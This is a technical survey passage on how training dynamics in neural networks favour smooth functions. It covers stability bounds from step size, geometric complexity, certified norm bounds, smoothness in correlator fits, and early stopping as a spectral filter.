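Even without a penalty, the size of the training steps limits where training can settle. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this limit to bound a Sobolev seminorm. They study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, near a minimum where the network fits every example.

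1. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, so the output depends on both only through z = W₁x. Let q be the derivative of the output with respect to z. The derivative with respect to W₁ is then qxᵀ, which has size |q||x|. The derivative with respect to x is W₁ᵀq, which has size at most ‖W₁‖|q|. Therefore |∂f/∂x| ≤ (‖W₁‖/|x|) · |∂f/∂W₁|.
2. Where every residual is zero, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the examples. Its eigenvalues add up to the average of |∇f(xᵢ)|², so a flat minimum has small gradients with respect to the weights. By step 1, it then also has small gradients with respect to the input, unless ‖W₁‖ is large.
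3. With step size η, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where the loss has curvature above 2/η in some direction, because small displacements along that direction grow. For SGD with batches of B examples, Ma and Ying require the average k-th power of the displacement (strictly, its k-fold tensor product) to stay bounded. They prove that each weight θⱼ then satisfies (1/N) Σᵢ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ)²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ.
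4. Adding this up over all P weights and applying step 1 gives a bound on the input gradients.

The final result is

[(1/N) Σᵢ |∂f(xᵢ)/∂x|²ᵏ]^(1/2k) ≤ (‖W₁‖ / minᵢ|xᵢ|) · (P/B)^(1/2k) · √(2B/η),

where the sizes of vectors and matrices are also 2k-norms. The left side is a Sobolev seminorm of order 1, with an average over the training points in place of an integral. For k = 1 it is the root-mean-square gradient.

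Larger steps tighten the bound for every k, and quadrupling the step size η halves it. Smaller batches tighten it only when k ≥ 2, because at k = 1 the batch size B cancels, leaving √(2P/η). At k = 2 the bound is proportional to B^¼, so reducing the batch from 256 examples to 16 halves it. Larger values of k give more weight to the examples with the steepest gradients, so small batches limit the steepest gradients more than they limit the average steepness.

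The bound can be very loose. With a million weights and a step size of 0.1, the bound at k = 1 is about 4,500 times ‖W₁‖/min|xᵢ|. The bound also depends on ‖W₁‖, which could be arbitrarily large in a ReLU network if later layers shrink to compensate. Ma and Ying note that training with small steps keeps the sizes of neighbouring layers in balance. In their network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, ‖W₁‖ rose only from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps.

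Their experiments support the link more strongly than the size of the bound does. They compared solutions from different step sizes and batch sizes, using the Fashion-MNIST network and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Solutions with small gradients with respect to the weights also had small gradients with respect to the input. Larger steps and smaller batches tended to reduce both.

The seminorm does not measure the function between the training points. Adding 0.1(1 − cos 200πx) to the earlier example function f changes neither the values nor the slopes at its 100 evenly spaced points, but it raises ∫(f′)² from 39 to about 2,013. Ma and Ying extend their bound to small balls around the training points, using the fact that a small change in x has the same effect as a small change in W₁. The extension also assumes that the gradient with respect to the weights does not grow too much nearby.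 The radius of the balls shrinks as ‖W₁‖ grows, and there is still no bound outside them.

### Step size and total variation

For two-layer ReLU networks with one input, step size also limits total variation across an interval. Mulayoff and colleagues proved in 2021 that if gradient descent can settle at a network that fits every example, then

∫ |f″(x)| ρ(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

The weight ρ(x) depends on how many examples lie on each side of x and how far away they are. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], it is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. A kink at 0.9 can therefore be about 800 times as large as one at the centre and contribute the same amount to the integral. The weight is small near the edges because a unit that is active on only a few examples contributes little to the average that determines the curvature of the loss.

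*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the condition that the network must fit every example. Its bound adds a term that grows with the square root of the training loss. This makes the bound useful for noisy labels, where an exact fit may need too many sharp bends. If the inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise, every exact fit has a weighted total variation of at least order N². Gradient descent cannot settle at such a fit unless its step size is at most of order 1/N², however wide the network is. The minimum-norm theorem, by contrast, describes a network that fits all the noise.

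Qiao and colleagues prove that, away from the ends of the data, the mean squared error falls like N^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, for targets with limited total variation. No kernel method can guarantee a rate that fast for all such targets. The proof assumes that training reaches a loss no higher than that of the true function on the same noisy labels. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a loss, but it did in their experiments for a wide range of step sizes. Larger steps gave fits with fewer linear pieces, but when the steps were too large, the network no longer fit the target well.

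### Neural shattering

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the stability condition to networks with many input variables and describes a function that violates the condition at every positive step size. Larger steps again give smoother functions, but the condition restricts them much less as the number of input variables grows.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, trace this to the weak constraint near the edge of the data. With one input variable, the edge is a small part of the data region, but in a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies within the outer 5% of the radius. A ReLU unit can then easily point in a direction that makes it active on only a few examples. Such a unit can have large weights and fit those examples closely while hardly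 affecting the curvature of the loss. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering", because the units divide the data into many small pieces.

They prove that the gap between training and test error still goes to zero as the number of examples, N, grows. But with d inputs, the worst-case error of stable networks cannot fall faster than N^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the error takes about 45 times as many examples with 10 inputs and about 10¹⁵ times as many with 100.

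Fits with small weights avoid this exponential dependence on dimension. In one of the team's experiments, gradient descent with a large step size had a mean squared error of about 1.1, and an explicit penalty on the weights reduced it to about 0.055. Large steps and small weights both limit total variation when the network has one input, but large steps are a poor substitute for small weights when it has many.

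### Passing through the kernel regime faster

Training can begin close to the kernel regime and learn features later. Some researchers use this to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. They propose that the network is slow to leave the kernel regime because patterns of error with small eigenvalues take a long time to shrink. In January 2026, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, using an optimiser that shrinks those patterns faster.

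Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step. The team used the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which changes the learning rate of a pattern with eigenvalue λ from λ to λ/(μ + λ), where μ is a constant they choose. For eigenvalues of 1, 1/16 and 1/256 and μ = 1/256, the rates become 0.996, 0.94 and 0.5. The network then learns the slowest pattern about half as fast as the fastest, instead of 1/256 as fast. As μ approaches zero, the method becomes Gauss–Newton, which learns all patterns at the same rate, except any below a numerical cutoff.

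With Levenberg–Marquardt training in the kernel regime, the network no longer learns low frequencies first. Each step is still a weighted sum of training gradients, so the proof of the minimum-norm theorem still applies. If the kernel stays constant and the loss reaches zero, the final function is therefore the same as with ordinary gradient descent.

Jiang and colleagues first fitted a sum of three sine waves with a small network. Gauss–Newton reduced the error at the first ten frequencies at nearly the same rate, but this benefit faded once the network left the kernel regime. They then reproduced grokking in several tasks, including modular addition, polynomial regression and MNIST. Scaling up the initial weights or the network's output kept ordinary training in the kernel regime for longer and delayed good test performance. Preconditioning made the delay much shorter.

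But final accuracy was often worse. On a modular arithmetic task, a small transformer trained with a version of Gauss–Newton improved sooner on new examples but stalled at 45% accuracy, while Adam reached 100%. On MNIST, following 2,000 Levenberg–Marquardt steps with 20,000 steps of AdamW (Adam with weight decay) recovered the accuracy lost with preconditioning alone. The team suggests that the preconditioned methods pass through the kernel regime quickly but then stay close to it, while AdamW goes on to learn features. The recovery fits this explanation, but it could also be due to AdamW's weight decay.

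## How is the Sobolev norm of a trained network measured?

For a network with one or two inputs, numerical integration gives the Sobolev norm to several digits, and interval arithmetic can add guaranteed error bounds. For a network with hundreds of inputs, researchers usually average the squared gradient over the data. A small value is evidence that training prefers smooth functions only if the trained network is smoother than other functions that satisfy the same constraints.

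### Random sampling

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule through the layers of a network and gives the derivatives of the output at a chosen input, exact up to rounding. For a single output, computing the whole gradient takes only a few times as long as computing the output, however many inputs there are. With M random points xₘ from a region of volume V, the squared norm of order 1 is approximately

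(V/M) Σₘ [f(xₘ)² + |∇f(xₘ)|²].

The typical error falls like 1/√M, where M is the number of points, so each further digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many points. Computing the norm of order 2 also requires the second derivatives, and a network with 784 inputs has 307,720 distinct second derivatives.

This estimate can be badly wrong. A ReLU network has zero second derivative at almost every point, so sampling gives a second-derivative seminorm of zero when the true value is infinite. Sampling can also miss narrow spikes that contribute heavily to the first-derivative seminorm. Three ReLU units can produce a tent of height 1 and width 0.000002, which adds 2 million to ∫(f′)², yet 50,000 random points between 0 and 1 miss it about nine times in ten. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) therefore argue in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*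 that point values alone cannot guarantee a tight bound on a norm.

### The average gradient on the data

*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) describes the exact integral of the squared gradient as intractable for networks with many inputs, and estimates it from the training points. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, named this estimate the geometric complexity:

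GC = (1/N) Σᵢ |∇f(xᵢ)|².

Here f is the network before its final activation, and |∇f|² is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a linear function, GC is the sum of the squared weights. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so its GC is the average of the regions' sums, weighted by the share of examples in each region. A large batch that represents those shares well therefore gives a good estimate of GC during training.

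The idea comes from the length of a graph. A curve of slope f′ has length √(1 + f′²) per unit of x, which is about 1 + ½f′² when the slope is small. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) extends this to the volume of the graph of a function with many inputs, then approximates the integral using the data points as a grid, with an equal share of the volume for each point. The result is an integral weighted by the density of the data. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) distinguishes that integral from the average over a sample, which is an unbiased estimate of it.

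The estimate is unbiased when the function is chosen independently of the sample. A trained network depends on its training points and may be flatter there than elsewhere, so it is safer to use held-out inputs. Even then, Dherin and colleagues note that a network can have low geometric complexity (GC) and still be very steep where there are no data.

They measured GC in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. All the networks compared reached zero training loss. Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave lower GC and higher test accuracy. As network width increased, GC followed a double-descent curve, as the test loss did, and past the peak, wider networks had lower GC.

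Dherin and colleagues attribute the effect of the learning rate h to the finite size of the steps. Gradient descent on a loss L follows the continuous path that lowers L + (h/4)|∇L|² more closely than the path that lowers L alone. The added term contains the squared gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. An inequality like Ma and Ying's, extended from the first layer to all layers, links these gradients to the gradients with respect to the input. The added term multiplies each squared gradient by a squared residual, so the effect fades as the network fits its data.

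GC also depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling every output of a classifier leaves its predicted classes unchanged but quadruples GC. A lower GC can therefore come from smaller outputs or from a smoother function.

### Fractional seminorms and Chebyshev coefficients

With one input, the squared Gagliardo seminorm of order ½ adds up |f(x) − f(y)|² / |x − y|² over all pairs of points. Computing it takes only values of f, but a grid of M points has M² pairs. Ghosh and colleagues used 5,000 points, or 25 million pairs. Where x = y, the formula gives 0/0, so the program has to use the limit, f′(x)². With d inputs, a full grid with M points per input would have M²ᵈ pairs, while choosing pairs at random brings back the sampling error.

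A Chebyshev expansion writes f(x) = Σ cₙTₙ(2x − 1), where Tₙ is the polynomial for which Tₙ(cos θ) = cos nθ. Substituting 2x − 1 = cos θ turns the expansion into a cosine series in θ, so different values of f at the two endpoints do not create a jump, as they do in a Fourier series. For example, f(x) = x has Fourier coefficients that fall only like 1/k, but it has only two nonzero Chebyshev coefficients. A fast cosine transform computes M coefficients from about M values of f in roughly M log M operations, without derivatives.

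The coefficients of a tanh network always eventually decay geometrically, because the network is an analytic function, while those of a ReLU network with a corner inside the interval eventually fall like 1/n². This rate depends on the activation function and not on training, so any effect of training must appear in the size of the earlier coefficients.

Ghosh and colleagues condense the coefficients into

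γ(s) = Σ log(1 + n²)(1 + n²)ˢ|cₙ|² / Σ (1 + n²)ˢ|cₙ|².

The quantity γ is the rate at which the logarithm of a squared Sobolev-type norm grows with its order s, and it is lower for smoother functions. The sums stop at n = 1,000, so at high orders γ approaches log(1 + 1,000²) ≈ 13.8 for any function, and only lower orders are informative.

### Certified bounds

Gründler and colleagues divide the input region into boxes and compute a guaranteed range for the network's values and derivatives on each box. They then multiply the lowest and highest possible values of the integrand on each box by the box's volume, which gives lower and upper bounds on that box's share of the integral.

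The function f(x) = tanh(3x) on [0, 1] illustrates the method. Its slope falls steadily from 3 to about 0.03, so on any box the slope is largest at the left end and smallest at the right end. The exact value of ∫(f′)² is 2.00.

| Division of [0, 1] | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 0.0009 | 9.00 |
| Two halves | 0.15 | 4.65 |
| Four quarters | 0.88 | 3.13 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the second row comes from the left half. Splitting only that half leaves a gap of 2.32 between the bounds, almost as small as the gap of 2.25 with four boxes.

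In a real network, the program carries intervals through the layers. It adds two intervals by adding their lower ends and their upper ends, and similar rules cover the other operations. To bound the derivatives, it applies the chain rule backwards with intervals in place of numbers. The resulting ranges can be too wide because interval arithmetic treats related quantities as if they varied independently. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, it gives x − x the range from −1 to 1. Using smaller boxes reduces this excess width.

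In each round, the program splits a set of boxes that together account for at least a share θ of the total gap. If splitting reduces the combined gap of those boxes to at most a fraction ρ of its previous value, the total gap falls to at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ) times its previous value. With θ = ρ = ½ this factor is ¾, so eight rounds reduce the total gap at least roughly tenfold.

The team tested the bounds on tanh networks with one input, using 100 random initialisations of each of two designs, a deep one with three hidden layers of 32 units and a wide one with a single layer of 200. They expressed the gap between the bounds as a fraction of the norm, which they estimated from 50,000 random samples. The gap shrank steadily in the untrained networks. After the networks learned a Gaussian peak, the gap was about ten times larger at first in the deep ones, then fell steeply as the program refined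 the boxes around the peak, and finally shrank at a geometric rate in both designs.

These tests check how accurate the bounds are rather than whether training favors small Sobolev norms, though one test with two inputs does bear on that question. Its target was a smoothed disc, equal to 1 inside a circle and 0 further out. The team trained the deep tanh network with weight decay to avoid spiky fits with a very high Sobolev norm, so they did not rely on ordinary training to produce a small norm.

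The theorem for order 1 requires a differentiable activation function, and the one for order 2 requires a twice-differentiable one, so ReLU networks get certified bounds only on the size of their values. The input dimension d is a more severe limit because each split divides a box into 2ᵈ smaller ones, which is 4 for two inputs and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image.

### What counts as evidence of a preference?

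A trained network's norm should be compared with the smallest norm that any function fitting the data can have. For the three data points in the earlier example, the minimum of ∫(f′)² is 4, so a value of 4.03 shows a strong preference for small norms. If the three labels were equal, the minimum would be 0, and the same value would show the opposite. With one input, the minimum at order 1 is easy to compute because straight lines between the data points attain it. Where no such formula exists, the network should be compared with other functions that satisfy the same constraints, preferably ones the same network could represent, because otherwise the result might reflect the architecture and not the training.

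An untrained network is a poor comparison for a trained one because it fits nothing. Dherin and colleagues found that deep ReLU networks start close to the zero function, with a geometric complexity (GC) near zero. They also found that GC fell as they corrupted more of the training labels, but networks trained on different labels are poor comparisons too, because they solve different problems.

### An equation with infinitely many solutions

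Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on a problem with many known alternatives. They wanted to recover correlation functions, which describe how strongly fluctuations at different points of a physical system are related. In the simplest setting, this is a single function G(z) for z between 0 and 1, with the symmetry

G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) G(1 − z),

where Δ is a given number. The equation determines the right half of the function from the left half but leaves the left half almost free. The team also supplied the behaviour near z = 0 and the value at one point z₀, usually 0.3, which they call the anchor.

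Infinitely many functions still fit. If b is any function with b(z) = b(1 − z) that is zero at z₀ and vanishes fast enough near z = 0, then adding (1 − z)^(−2Δ) b(z) to one solution gives another.

The networks had two or three hidden layers of 64 or 128 units with tanh or GELU activations. The team trained them with Adam to reduce both the violations of the equation at 200 to 400 points and the error at the anchor. They ran each problem 100 times from different starting weights.

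Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Reveal a Universal Bias in Conformal Correlators*, report six examples with a reference function over nearly the whole interval. They defined the error at each z as the difference from the reference value, divided by 1 plus the size of that value. They averaged this error over the 100 runs, and its largest size for z between 0.01 and 0.9 ranged from 0.07% to 2.4% across the six examples. For the two functions from a three-dimensional model of a magnet, the reference was a numerical approximation, which also supplied the anchor.

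The largest spread between runs was smaller than the largest error in four of the six examples and larger in the other two. The spread was also small for another simple system, with Δ = ¼. At z = ½, the networks gave 2.738 with a standard deviation of 0.005, while the exact value is 2.707. The symmetry equation does not constrain G at that point, because it reduces to G(½) = G(½). Training therefore selected nearly the same function every time for this system, and it was close to the physical one but measurably different.

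ReLU networks gave rougher functions and less accurate results, so the reported runs used only tanh and GELU. Part of the preference for small Sobolev norms may therefore come from what the network can easily represent.

### Are the correct functions the smoothest?

To test smoothness without a network, Ghosh and colleagues took the exact function for Δ = 0.8 and added

a(1 − z)^(−2Δ) [u³ − z₀(1 − z₀)u²], with u = z(1 − z).

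Every value of a gives a function with the same symmetry, anchor and leading behaviour near zero. The team subtracted the constant 1 from each function, took the left half of the interval and stretched it to unit length. They then computed the squared seminorm of order ½ and a variant of it. The variant replaces the seminorm's kernel, 1/|x − y|², with one that gives close pairs of points less weight near the ends of the interval, based on how correlation functions extend to complex numbers.

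| Value of a | −500 | −100 | 0 (exact) | 100 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard seminorm, squared | 7.522 | 2.044 | 2.273 | 3.143 | 13.010 |
| Reweighted seminorm, squared | 0.7867 | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.187 | 0.636 |

Both seminorms are clearly larger for the large deformations, but the standard seminorm is lower at a = −100 than for the exact function. Of these five functions, the exact one has the lowest reweighted seminorm. Other values of a, however, give lower values. Since the added term is proportional to a, each squared seminorm is a quadratic in a, and the table determines its coefficients. The standard seminorm is smallest near a = −86, and the reweighted seminorm is smallest near a = 35, where it is about 1.5% below its value for the exact function.

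For orders between about 1 and 2, the Chebyshev measure γ(s) was lower for the exact function than for the functions at a = −100 and a = 100. In a second example, from a family of two-dimensional models, a slightly deformed function had lower values of both seminorms than the exact one.

A third test mixed solutions from different physical systems, with a = 0 again giving the exact function for the system with Δ = ¼. The standard seminorm was lowest near a = 100 and the reweighted one near a = 25, while the measure based on Chebyshev coefficients selected a function near a = −62. The squared curvature of the graph, integrated along its length, was lowest at a = −2.6. The trained networks mostly stayed within 1% of the function at a = 0, so the curvature measure came closest to matching them. For a similar mixture with Δ = ⅛, however, its minimum was at a = −23.5, where the function differs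 from the exact one by a few percent.

Theory gives little reason to expect better agreement. Even in the kernel regime, tanh and GELU networks minimise a norm stronger than every Sobolev norm, and these were small networks trained with Adam. The comparisons also require seminorms for the trained networks, but give them only for the exact and deformed functions.

### Replacing the network with polynomials

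Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the network with 20 Chebyshev polynomials. Fitting the coefficients to the symmetry equation and the anchor is then a linear least-squares problem, which they could solve to high precision. Without a further condition, the solutions are generally poor approximations to the physical function. The team therefore added the penalty

10⁻⁴ Σ μ²ⁿ|cₙ|², with μ > 1,

which suppresses rapid oscillations. With a suitable μ, the fits were very accurate for two models of magnets, even without an anchor. This is good evidence that smoothness can select the right function, since the fit involves neither a network nor gradient descent.

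The amount of smoothing had to differ between problems. A fixed μ of 1.2285 gave reasonable fits for some functions but failed for others, including the one with Δ = ¼. The best fits for the two magnets used μ = 1.6 in two dimensions and μ = 5 in three. The three values of μ multiply the squared coefficient of the highest polynomial by about 2,500, 6 × 10⁷ and 4 × 10²⁶ respectively. Choosing μ well required knowing the answer, whereas the networks worked across all the problems with similar settings. However, prior knowledge also influenced the network settings, because the team preferred smooth activations partly because these matched known functions better.

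### Why the evidence is circumstantial

Ghosh and colleagues call their evidence for a smoothness principle "encouraging but circumstantial". They have not found a measure whose exact minimum is always the physical function, and their measures disagree about functions close to it. The networks also produce an answer for any anchor. Extremely high false anchors led to a large training loss, but they have no general way to reject a wrong anchor or to distinguish two physical functions that satisfy the same conditions.

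Niarchos and Papageorgakis (2026), in *Neural Networks, Dispersion Relations and the Thermal Bootstrap*, show that the result can depend heavily on the anchor. In their harder problem, networks represent four unknown functions of a distance r, and the goal is to find a coefficient whose exact value is 15.06. They trained 1,000 times with each kind of anchor and kept the ten runs with the lowest loss.

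| Information supplied | Estimated coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Correct values of all four functions at r = 0.7 | 15.06 ± 0.03 |
| Only the behaviour near r = 1 | 13.3 ± 2.8 |
| Incorrect values at r = 0.7 | 28.8 ± 4.1 |

The incorrect values could be detected from the spread between runs but not from the training loss, which was comparable to the loss with the correct values. Niarchos and Papageorgakis then used a small spread as a guide in a problem where they did not know the anchor values, and obtained 9.37 ± 0.44 for a quantity that is about 7.7 according to two independent calculations.

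## What do limited training time and limited capacity do?

A network with a large error at high frequencies may need more training, or it may be unable to represent those frequencies at all. After short training, the network has learned the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues and almost nothing of the rest. Limited capacity leaves an error that more training can't remove, and rounding errors can have a similar effect. Changing the length of training, the size of the network and the numerical precision one at a time usually shows which limit applies.

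### The training-time filter

In the kernel regime, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the residual's coefficient on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If the network's output starts at zero and the target has coefficient c, the network's own coefficient after t steps is

[1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ] c.

The factor in brackets is the fraction of the target's coefficient that the network has learned. For small ηλ it is close to 1 − exp(−ηλt), so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps gives almost the same function. The fraction is near 1 when ηλt is large and near ηλt when it is small. A convenient cutoff is ηλt = 1, where the fraction is 63%.

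Suppose the eigenvalue at frequency k is λ = λ₁/k² and the step size is η = 1/λ₁. After t steps, ηλt = t/k², so the cutoff frequency is √t, and doubling the cutoff takes 4 times as many steps. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/k⁴ instead, the cutoff is t^¼, and doubling it takes 16 times as many steps. For ReLU networks with one input, the eigenvalues fall like 1/k² when both layers contribute equally to the kernel and like 1/k⁴ when only the output layer trains.

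| Steps | Cutoff with λ ∝ 1/k² | Cutoff with λ ∝ 1/k⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 |

With exponentially falling eigenvalues, such as exp(−k), doubling the number of steps would raise the cutoff by only 0.7.

The cutoff is gradual. The learned fraction drops from 90% to 10% as the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 22, which corresponds to the frequency rising by a factor of 4.7 under the 1/k² rule and 2.2 under the 1/k⁴ rule. After 10,000 steps under the 1/k² rule, the network has learned 90% of a wave at frequency 66 and 10% of one at frequency 308.

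This filter assumes a constant kernel. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the number of training steps for two-layer ReLU networks that have one input and whose switching points also move during training. The proof assumes bounded output weights, switching points that start evenly spaced, and a step size of order 1/n for n hidden units. It tracks the error after integrating it twice. Under these assumptions, halving the error in the k-th mode, a pattern close to a sine wave, takes at least on the order of k steps. For very wide networks whose squared output weights vary little from unit to unit, the minimum rises to order k². With fixed switching points, it is of order k⁴, in line with the filter. Moving the switching points could therefore speed up the learning of high frequencies, but these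 are only lower bounds, and actual training may be much slower.

### Early stopping and an explicit penalty

Leaving out high frequencies can be useful when the labels are noisy. Suppose the target has coefficient c on some eigenfunction, the noise adds a random error of variance σ² to it, and the network retains a fraction m of the noisy coefficient. The expected squared error is

(1 − m)²c² + m²σ²,

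which is smallest at m = c²/(c² + σ²). Many targets have smaller coefficients at higher frequencies, whereas independent label noise has about the same typical size at all of them. The best fraction to retain then falls as frequency rises, just as the training-time filter does. Stopping early is a form of regularisation for this reason.

The usual explicit alternative adds a penalty on the squared RKHS norm to the loss and trains to convergence. For one eigenfunction, the network's coefficient a then minimises

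½(a − c)² + ½μa²/λ,

where μ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is a = cλ/(λ + μ). Setting μ = 1/(ηt) makes the two methods comparable, because both filters then depend only on x = ηλt. Gradient descent retains about 1 − exp(−x), and the penalty retains x/(1 + x). Here are the retained fractions for eigenvalues that fall like 1/k² and a cutoff at frequency 10:

| Frequency | Early stopping | Squared-norm penalty |
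| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 5 | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 22% | 20% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 3.8% |

The filters nearly coincide at high frequencies, where both are close to x. They differ mainly below the cutoff. At frequency 5, early stopping removes 2% of the wave and the penalty removes 20%. Early stopping retains more at every frequency, but at most about 1.3 times as much. A weaker penalty would preserve more of the low frequencies but also let through more of the high ones.

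The better filter depends on the target. If the target's squared coefficients are proportional to the eigenvalues, the penalty with the right μ retains exactly the best fraction at every frequency. If the target contains only low frequencies, early stopping has the advantage of leaving them almost intact.

Early stopping also produces a function with a smaller RKHS norm than the final fit, though not the smallest norm possible for its training error. For example, if a target has coefficient 1 on each of two eigenfunctions with eigenvalues 1 and 1/16, gradient descent at ηt = 4 has a squared error of 0.607 and a squared RKHS norm of 1.75. The penalised solution with the same squared error has a squared norm of 1.61, which is by construction the smallest possible for that error. As t grows or μ shrinks to zero, both methods approach the minimum-norm fit.

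### The effect of the activation function

Lucey (2025), in *Gradient Descent as a Shrinkage Operator for Spectral Bias*, derives the same filter for a network with one input, fixed and evenly spaced switching points, and trainable output weights. Lucey compares the filter with a hard cutoff that keeps the K eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues in full and discards the rest. With a step size of 1/λ₁, gradient descent needs about λ₁/λ_K steps to retain K eigenfunctions, and proportionally more if the step size is smaller.

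The activation function determines how quickly this number grows. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 gives eigenvalues of order 1/k², a ReLU unit gives 1/k⁴, and a squared ReLU gives 1/k⁶. Doubling K therefore takes about 4, 16 and 64 times as many steps, respectively. In Lucey's calculations, ReLU sometimes needed almost a thousand times as many steps as the jump activation to retain the same number of eigenfunctions, and the squared ReLU almost a million times as many. A tanh unit behaves like the jump activation when its input is scaled up enough to make it steep.

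With some activation functions, early stopping doesn't filter out the higher frequencies that the network can represent. The sinc function, sin(πx)/(πx), produces nearly equal eigenvalues up to a frequency set by the width of its central bump, and tiny ones above that frequency. Short training therefore shrinks the components at all the frequencies the network can represent by about the same factor.

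Lucey tested this by fitting one row of a photograph, using 256 pixels and 1,024 hidden units, and comparing the results with the best fit using the first K sine waves. When Lucey chose the number of training steps to retain K eigenfunctions, ReLU and tanh networks closely matched this benchmark, but networks of narrow sinc or Gaussian bumps gained nothing from shorter training. When Lucey instead fixed the number of steps at 100 and adjusted the width of the bumps to suit K, the sinc and Gaussian networks matched the benchmark, while ReLU and tanh networks gained little. The cutoff therefore came from training time in the ReLU network and from capacity in the sinc network. The test covers one signal and trains only the output weights, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how well stopping rules work in deep networks.

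### Capacity and speed

Wang and Gu separate the two limits exactly for their linear models with fixed basis functions. Let χₖ be the wave at frequency k, scaled to norm 1, and let Pχₖ be the closest function to it that the model can produce. The capacity at frequency k is

ℓₖ = ‖Pχₖ‖²,

the share of the wave's squared size that the model can represent. It lies between 0 and 1.

The representable part Pχₖ is a sum of the model's eigenfunctions. Let ϖⱼ be the share of its squared size that lies along the eigenfunction with eigenvalue λⱼ, so that these shares add up to 1. The speed at frequency k is the weighted average λ̄ₖ = Σⱼ ϖⱼλⱼ. If the residual contains only frequency k, one gradient step reduces it there by a fraction

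η ℓₖ λ̄ₖ.

A weak response can therefore come from low capacity, slow learning or both. Other frequencies in the residual also affect the error at k, because waves are generally not eigenfunctions of the model.

A similar factorisation holds for the whole run if the target is the single wave χₖ, the model starts at zero and the step size is at most 1/λ₁. The model's amplitude at frequency k after t steps is

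Γₜ = ℓₖ(1 − ρₜ), where ρₜ = Σⱼ ϖⱼ(1 − ηλⱼ)ᵗ.

Here ρₜ is the fraction of the attainable part still missing, and it falls from 1 to 0. An amplitude of 0.2 could mean either that the model can represent only a fifth of the wave and has learned all of that fifth, or that it can represent the whole wave and has 80% left to learn.

Three choices of basis show the possibilities.

| Basis | Capacity | Speed | Behaviour during training |
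| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waves up to frequency 20, all of norm 1 | 1 up to 20, then 0 | Equal | All represented frequencies improve together |
| The same waves, each divided by 1 + k | 1 up to 20, then 0 | Falls like 1/(1 + k)² | Low frequencies improve first |
| A few orthogonal polynomials, all of norm 1 | Falls at high frequencies | Equal | High frequencies respond weakly at every stage |

Wang and Gu ran the first case with a step size of 0.01. After t steps, the response was 1 − 0.99ᵗ at every represented frequency, or 63% after 100 steps and 99% after 500, so low frequencies did not converge faster than high ones.

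The polynomial case used the first 12 Legendre polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1 and the target |x|^(−0.3). After 2,000 steps, the average response relative to the target was 4.14 times as large in a low-frequency band as in a high-frequency band. Differences in learning speed can't have caused this apparent spectral bias, because all 12 eigenvalues equal 1 and training multiplies the whole representable part of the target by 1 − 0.99ᵗ. The ratio between the bands was therefore the same after the first step as after the last.

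Any finite basis must have low capacity for most high frequencies. Each eigenfunction has norm 1, so its squared Fourier coefficients add up to 1, and the capacities for all frequencies add up to n, the number of basis functions. For example, twelve polynomials have a total capacity of 12, spread over infinitely many frequencies.

Wang and Gu prove a rate for this decline. Suppose the Fourier coefficients of the basis functions fall at least as fast as 1/kᵃ and those of the target fall no faster than 1/kᵇ, with b < a. The response relative to the target is then at most a constant times 1/k^(a−b), however long training lasts. The constant grows with √(n/λₙ), where λₙ is the smallest eigenvalue, so the bound may be too loose to be useful at moderate frequencies.

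### When do lower frequencies come first?

To compare speeds alone, Wang and Gu measure how close the model is to the best fit it can attain. They train the same model separately on two waves, at frequencies k and k′, and ask which run first reduces this gap to a fraction ε of its initial size. The wave at k is certain to finish first if

λ̄ₖ′ < κ(ε) · 1/(Σⱼ ϖⱼ/λⱼ),

where the shares ϖⱼ are those for k, and κ(ε) is an explicit number, about 0.33 for ε = 0.1. The expression 1/(Σⱼ ϖⱼ/λⱼ) is the harmonic mean of the eigenvalues, which small eigenvalues pull down strongly. A cautious estimate of the speed at k must therefore be at least three times a generous estimate of the speed at k′.

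This condition does not involve frequency, so lower frequencies are learned first only if the basis gives them larger eigenvalues, as it does when each wave is divided by 1 + k. With other weights, the same theorem could guarantee the opposite order.

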